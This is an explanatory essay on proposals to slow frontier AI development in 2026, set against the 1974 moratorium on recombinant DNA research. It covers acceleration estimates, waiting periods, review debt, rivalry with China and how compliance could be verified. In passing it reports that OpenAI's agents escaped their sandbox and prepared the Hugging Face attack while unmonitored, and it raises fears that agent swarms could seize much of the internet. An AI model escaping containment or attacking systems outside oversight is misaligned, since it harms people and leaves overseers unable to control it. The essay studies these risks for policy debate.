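A standing citizens' council would help people respond sooner to a new risk. People could also slow the work itself, which would give them more time to respond. Molecular biologists did this in 1974, when they postponed some of the first genetic engineering experiments before anyone had been hurt. The heads of several AI companies now say they want to slow down too, though they disagree about who should set the pace.

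### The pause of 1974

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another. A bacterium that takes up the combined molecule, called recombinant DNA, can copy it every time it divides. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1971 another biologist, Robert Pollack, objected that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

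Two years later, scientists at a conference voted to ask the US National Academy of Sciences to study the danger. The academy turned to Berg, who published an open letter with ten colleagues in July 1974. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

- giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that those bacteria did not already carry
- joining DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria

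The request was voluntary, and scientists seem to have kept to it. In February 1975 about 150 people met for four days at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need sealed cabinets and weakened bacteria, and the most dangerous ones would stay on hold.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, issued guidelines along these lines on 23 June 1976. It began relaxing them in 1978, as experience proved reassuring. By the early 1980s most recombinant DNA work needed little or no special approval.

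Berg's letter came about three years after Pollack's objection. That delay would be far too long at an AI company, but it was soon enough in biology because researchers were still working out the techniques. The general halt then lasted seven months. The research is not known to have caused the feared harm, so nobody can say how much time was left or whether the pause prevented anything. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later argued that the fears had been exaggerated.

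### Why biologists could stop

Only a few laboratories could do recombinant DNA experiments in 1974, and their leaders mostly knew one another. Few had money at stake, since Genentech, the first company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976. Many depended on NIH grants, which the agency could withdraw from anyone who broke its guidelines.

The experiments were also easy to separate from other research. A biologist who gave up tumour viruses for a few months could still study almost everything else. AI development is harder to divide, because a single training run can make a model better at both medicine and hacking. Developers can still separate some activities, such as using a new model to build the next one, and one of this year's proposals depends on that.

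Biologists also had a specific task to work on in the time they gained. After Asilomar, Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama developed a strain of *E. coli* that needed nutrients it was unlikely to find outside a laboratory, and the NIH approved it in 1976. The closest thing AI researchers have to a weakened bacterium is the sandbox, and OpenAI's agents got out of the one they were running in.

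Competition weakened restraint. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, competing to clone the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the results, and the public learned about the experiment months later.

### Who had been left out

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda and concentrated on laboratory safety. Journalists could attend, but nearly everyone with a say was a scientist. Senator Edward Kennedy called the scientists' effort commendable but inadequate, because scientists alone had decided to impose the moratorium and then to lift it. The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree in four days, but it also meant they settled how to do the research safely without discussing its purpose.

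People in Cambridge, Massachusetts, reopened part of the question in the summer of 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings on 23 June, the day the NIH released its guidelines, and on 7 July. The city council asked for a three-month halt to that work, later extended it by three more, and appointed a review board of residents, including a nurse and a businessman who sold heating oil. After months of testimony, the board recommended allowing the research under the federal guidelines and some extra safeguards, and the council wrote these conditions into law in February 1977.

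The residents took about seven months, roughly as long as the scientists' own moratorium, and reached a similar conclusion. This is some evidence that ordinary people won't simply ban what they don't understand. Cambridge held its review after the moratorium, so Harvard had to wait twice. A public review delays researchers much less if it runs during a pause that is already under way.

### The calls to slow AI in 2026

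On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, employees of AI companies published an open letter called Pacing the Frontier. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 people signed it, from every US frontier AI company. The signatories wanted the government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Berg's group had asked colleagues to stop two specific kinds of experiment. The AI employees made a weaker request, for the means to slow down later, but more people could sign it.

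In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute organised an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Two months later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year, with the backing of a new international organisation.

In his September essay, Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them for alignment risks was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal. If slowing down gave researchers even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they used it to advance alignment, he thinks they could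 greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Two developments had changed his mind. One was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was the Hugging Face attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

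Amodei's three-step plan begins with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third step, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

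The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay within 48 hours, although Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said the details still needed work. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety concerns. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

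### How much AI speeds up its own development

Most of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of people losing control, because any weakness in how a model is secured and monitored would matter more if the model could build its own successor. Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development work by August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

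That share does not translate directly into speed. Suppose the 26% is a share of working time, and Claude does its part instantly while everything else takes as long as before. Research would then go

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude needs time and supervision.

METR measured the speed more directly in its November report on Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities had been growing 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving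 nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. On a simple reading, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so without it Anthropic would be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before.

Other measures of the effect are much more dramatic:

| Measure at Anthropic | Reported increase |
|---|---|
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Staff's estimates of their own productivity with the best internal model, October 2026 | About 12 times |
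| Growth rate of capability scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times |

Writing eight times as much code does not increase research output eightfold, because coding is only part of the job. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the code was as good and as concise as before, the increase still implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. METR considered the staff estimates very weak evidence, because people answered informal polls with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic for relying on a survey in its February risk report, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

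Some evidence also points against a lasting doubling. Estimates from earlier in the autumn were lower, at 1.5 times or more for one Anthropic model and 1.7 for another. Mowshowitz concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could argue that there was a single jump, with Anthropic's Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. The higher estimate depends on unreleased models, whose scores outsiders can't check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two of METR's own reservations: the index measures tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later year look fast.

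METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. People still direct the work and mostly use AI as an assistant. METR saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would slow progress over the following year, but it had little confidence in that conclusion.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended redacting some of the evidence, saying the full evidence could show others how to go faster. Publishing the strongest evidence for a slowdown might therefore help competitors speed up.

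### A speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November, Amodei published a sequel that proposed principles for legislation. He still considered stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wanted the law to limit how quickly companies can use one model to build the next.

Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes Amodei's proposal for an initial period of 60 to 90 days in which a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work. A qualified government agency could extend the wait. Developers could still use AI to assist research, because Amodei distinguishes this from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor without human involvement.

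Under Amodei's proposal, regulators could also block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. An agency would set capability thresholds, and a developer could pass one only if its safety measures had improved to match. Amodei prefers these thresholds to caps on computing power but did not say what they should be. His rules would bind only frontier companies, and states could go further than the federal law.

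Anthropic itself adopted a shorter version, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company also delayed the start of its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had already paused the general release of new frontier models.

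A waiting period slows research less than its length suggests, because researchers can carry on with the older model. If research goes a times as fast with the older model as with no AI, and b times as fast with the new one, a wait of w days costs

w × (1 − a/b)

days of progress at the new model's speed. To take invented values, let a be 1.6 and b be 2. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then cost about 3 days of progress, and a 90-day wait would cost 18.

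A 90-day rule would hold research back more when new models come quickly. Anthropic finished training one of its unreleased models in July 2026, another in August or September, and a third in September or October. Under the rule, its researchers would have had to work with much older models until October, when they could first have used the July model for capabilities research. By then Anthropic had finished training at least one successor and perhaps two.

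Even so, the waiting period may be more useful for giving reviewers time than for slowing research. Ninety days would have been enough for METR's 11-week review of Anthropic, but 14 days would be shorter than the 20 business days in the AEF-1 testing standard. Amodei argues in favor of the shorter period that it would at least prevent a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

### OpenAI's position

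OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours later. The company argued that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding, so it proposed limits on how much more intelligent than people AI may become. The limits would rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman wrote on X that it was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

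Before passing each threshold, measured by perplexity and other tests, developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the models were doing. OpenAI has a reason to start with monitoring, since no one was monitoring its agents while they prepared the Hugging Face attack.

The two companies agree that more capable models should require better safeguards. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, they differ mainly on who decides. Amodei wants this decided by law, while OpenAI relies on standards agreed among companies and gives governments no specific role. OpenAI also does not say what would happen to a company that broke the agreement.

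Such an agreement may be hard to reach. In October, The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reported that Altman had explained to employees three proposals the industry was discussing. The article called it doubtful that every frontier developer would accept the same one.

### Two clocks and a rule

Neither company has proposed tying the pace of development directly to how long checking takes. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish two durations for that purpose. The time to build runs from the start of training until a model is ready for release. The time to check is how long independent reviewers need to establish what the model can now do, what people can no longer trust it with, and what remains unexplained.

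Publishing these numbers would not slow anyone down, so Rosenbacke and colleagues add a completion rule. The developer states in advance what reviewers must finish before it takes the next important step, and it waits if that work is unfinished. The requirements might include completing certain tests, investigating serious incidents, and either resolving or explicitly accepting each uncertainty.

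Without such a rule, review debt can grow even if the reviewers work steadily. Let Fₙ be the number of findings that reviewers make about generation n, tₙ the days until the company starts training the next generation, and c the number of findings that reviewers resolve per day. The debt carried forward is

Dₙ = Dₙ₋₁ + Fₙ − c × tₙ

or zero, if that is negative. In the following invented example, each model produces 40 findings and reviewers resolve one every three days. The company builds faster each time because its models help with the work.

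| Generation | Days until the next starts | Debt carried in | New findings | Resolved | Debt carried forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 120 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Second | 90 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
| Third | 60 | 10 | 40 | 20 | 30 |

The company starts its fourth generation with 30 unresolved findings, even though the models have not become worse and the reviewers have not slowed down. Clearing those findings would take 90 days, and by then the company may have started a fifth generation.

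If the company were not allowed to start a new generation until reviewers had resolved every finding, it would wait an extra 30 days after the second generation and 60 after the third. Each generation would take at least 120 days, however fast the company could build. The company could avoid the waits by doubling the number of reviewers, provided they could work on different findings at the same time. The rule would therefore give it a commercial reason to pay for checking, which a fixed 90-day wait does not.

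The count leaves out how serious each finding is. One might be a badly worded refusal and another an unexplained message between agents. A company could also make its debt look smaller by combining findings, starting the building clock late, or writing the rule so narrowly that it excludes the findings hardest to explain. Rosenbacke and colleagues want an independent supervisor to keep both clocks and publish any change to the counting rules and any decision to override them. They also want the public to see the reviewers' open questions and disagreements alongside the numbers.

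A company could publish its clocks and its rule next week without anyone's permission. Under Rosenbacke and colleagues' proposal, the contract that gives the supervisor the power to stop work would also set any binding consequences.

### Rivals and antitrust law

A developer that pauses while others continue may lose its lead without making anyone safer. Anthropic gave this as its reason for dropping its pledge to pause. OpenAI complains that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors follow similar standards, and says its September pause hurt its competitive position.

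Short delays seem manageable, however. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* recounts that Anthropic held back Mythos from February to June, which Amodei said probably used up much of a lead of several months. Anthropic remained a leading developer and went public in November. Its share price rose by about 7% on the morning it announced the six-week delay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. None of this shows that a company could stop alone for a year.

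An agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly would remove the disadvantage, but it might break antitrust law, since customers usually benefit when companies compete. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver. A legally required waiting period would be simpler in this respect, because companies wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves.

Some critics think companies want such laws for their own benefit. The New Indian Express answers Trump's question about industries seeking regulation by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and shape it to suit themselves. Amodei's proposal reduces this danger by exempting smaller companies, and he would keep companies liable for harm even when they comply. But a small company that reached the frontier would need approval from an agency whose thresholds its larger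 competitors had helped design.

### China

Amodei's main argument against a full pause is that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He wants to slow development in democratic countries while restricting China's access to advanced chips and foreign data centres. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, does not consider the argument strong, because he thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests and the US has other ways to hold China back.

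A longer slowdown would put more of the American lead at risk. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the open-weight models that trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, are both Chinese. If American companies alone stopped for a year, Chinese developers could plausibly catch up on those tasks, though they might progress more slowly with no leader to learn from. A waiting period that delayed American developers by 18 days per generation would narrow the gap much more slowly.

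The New Indian Express objects that Amodei wants to slow down and widen the American lead at the same time. It draws on a model of a race between two countries by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the countries, the winner's advantage, the cost of losing control, and uncertainty about whether there is a prize at all. Four situations can result:

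- Both countries pause.
- Both race.
- Both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat.
- The leader pauses while the other sprints to catch up.

Amodei's essay seems to assume the last of these and to rely on chip controls to prevent the sprint. In the model, though, the sprint ends when the country behind becomes more worried about a catastrophe, and reducing its supply of chips does not make it more worried. If this is right, American officials should put more effort into giving China evidence about incidents. But the model is very simple and leaves out the possibility that a country without enough chips cannot sprint even if it wants to.

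The Chinese government has agreed to talk with the United States about AI, but neither government has agreed to slow down. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The channel could help the two governments share the kind of evidence that makes a country more worried about AI. But Trump said that month that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Amodei himself considers the higher levels of global agreement unlikely.

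### Whether anyone could check

When the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned most nuclear tests in 1963, they left out underground tests, which were hard to detect from a distance. Later treaties limited missiles, which satellites could count. Amodei cites one of those treaties as a model for a speed limit on AI development, but compliance would be harder to check because a data centre training a new model looks much the same from outside as one answering users' questions.

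Countries have accepted closer inspection before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites. But inspectors at a data centre would need to see which programs were running, and governments would worry about spying as well as cheating.

A delay is hard to verify even when only one company is involved. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the run begin in January. The company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in October. That makes the delay more likely to be real, since a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

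The 14-day rule is harder to check, because Anthropic exempts safety work and decides what counts as that. For example, if an engineer uses the new model to find out why training runs fail, the answer could make the next model safer and also let the company train it faster. An embedded evaluator with access to the logs could question such cases, but a regulator would need to define the exemption before a competitor could trust it.

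OpenAI's preferred measure has a similar weakness. OpenAI calculates its perplexity figures on its own internal code, so others cannot reproduce them. Developers could solve this by giving an independent tester a common, secret set of text, if they could agree on what it should contain.

### What a delay would cost, and what it would buy

Slower development also delays whatever benefits AI can bring. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so the harm from delay is concrete to him. If a major treatment arrived 18 days late, some people would die waiting for it, and many more would die if it arrived two years late. Most of the people who would have benefited do not decide how much risk to accept.

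AI Snake Oil's *AI as Normal Technology* objects more broadly, arguing that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and stay under the control of people and organisations. If so, drastic measures meant to control a superintelligence could make things worse, for example by increasing inequality. The paper recommends reducing uncertainty and making society more resilient instead. Better evidence about AI-driven research would also be useful on this view, so the objection does not conflict with publishing the two clocks.

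Fist and Khan take a middle position. They want the US government to prepare now so that it could slow automated research if necessary, choosing policies that would do little damage if the danger turns out to be exaggerated. This seems sensible for anything that takes years to set up, such as a way to inspect data centres. But the government would still have to decide when to slow research, and the companies' own evidence suggests that it could face that decision soon.

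It remains unclear whether developers would use the time well. Anthropic says that during its delay it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and plans to move more than 100 others. This is real work. However, the number of issues means little without knowing how serious they were, and securing internal systems is a more familiar problem than aligning a model.

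It is less clear what more time would produce for alignment than it was for Curtiss, who knew what sort of bacterium he was trying to make. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, has said that the company does not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei never explains why he believes AI can be built safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. Extra time could help researchers develop a plan, but they can't say in advance how much they need.

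Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its safety and security progress by January. As Tech Trenches notes, the company also decides what counts as satisfactory.
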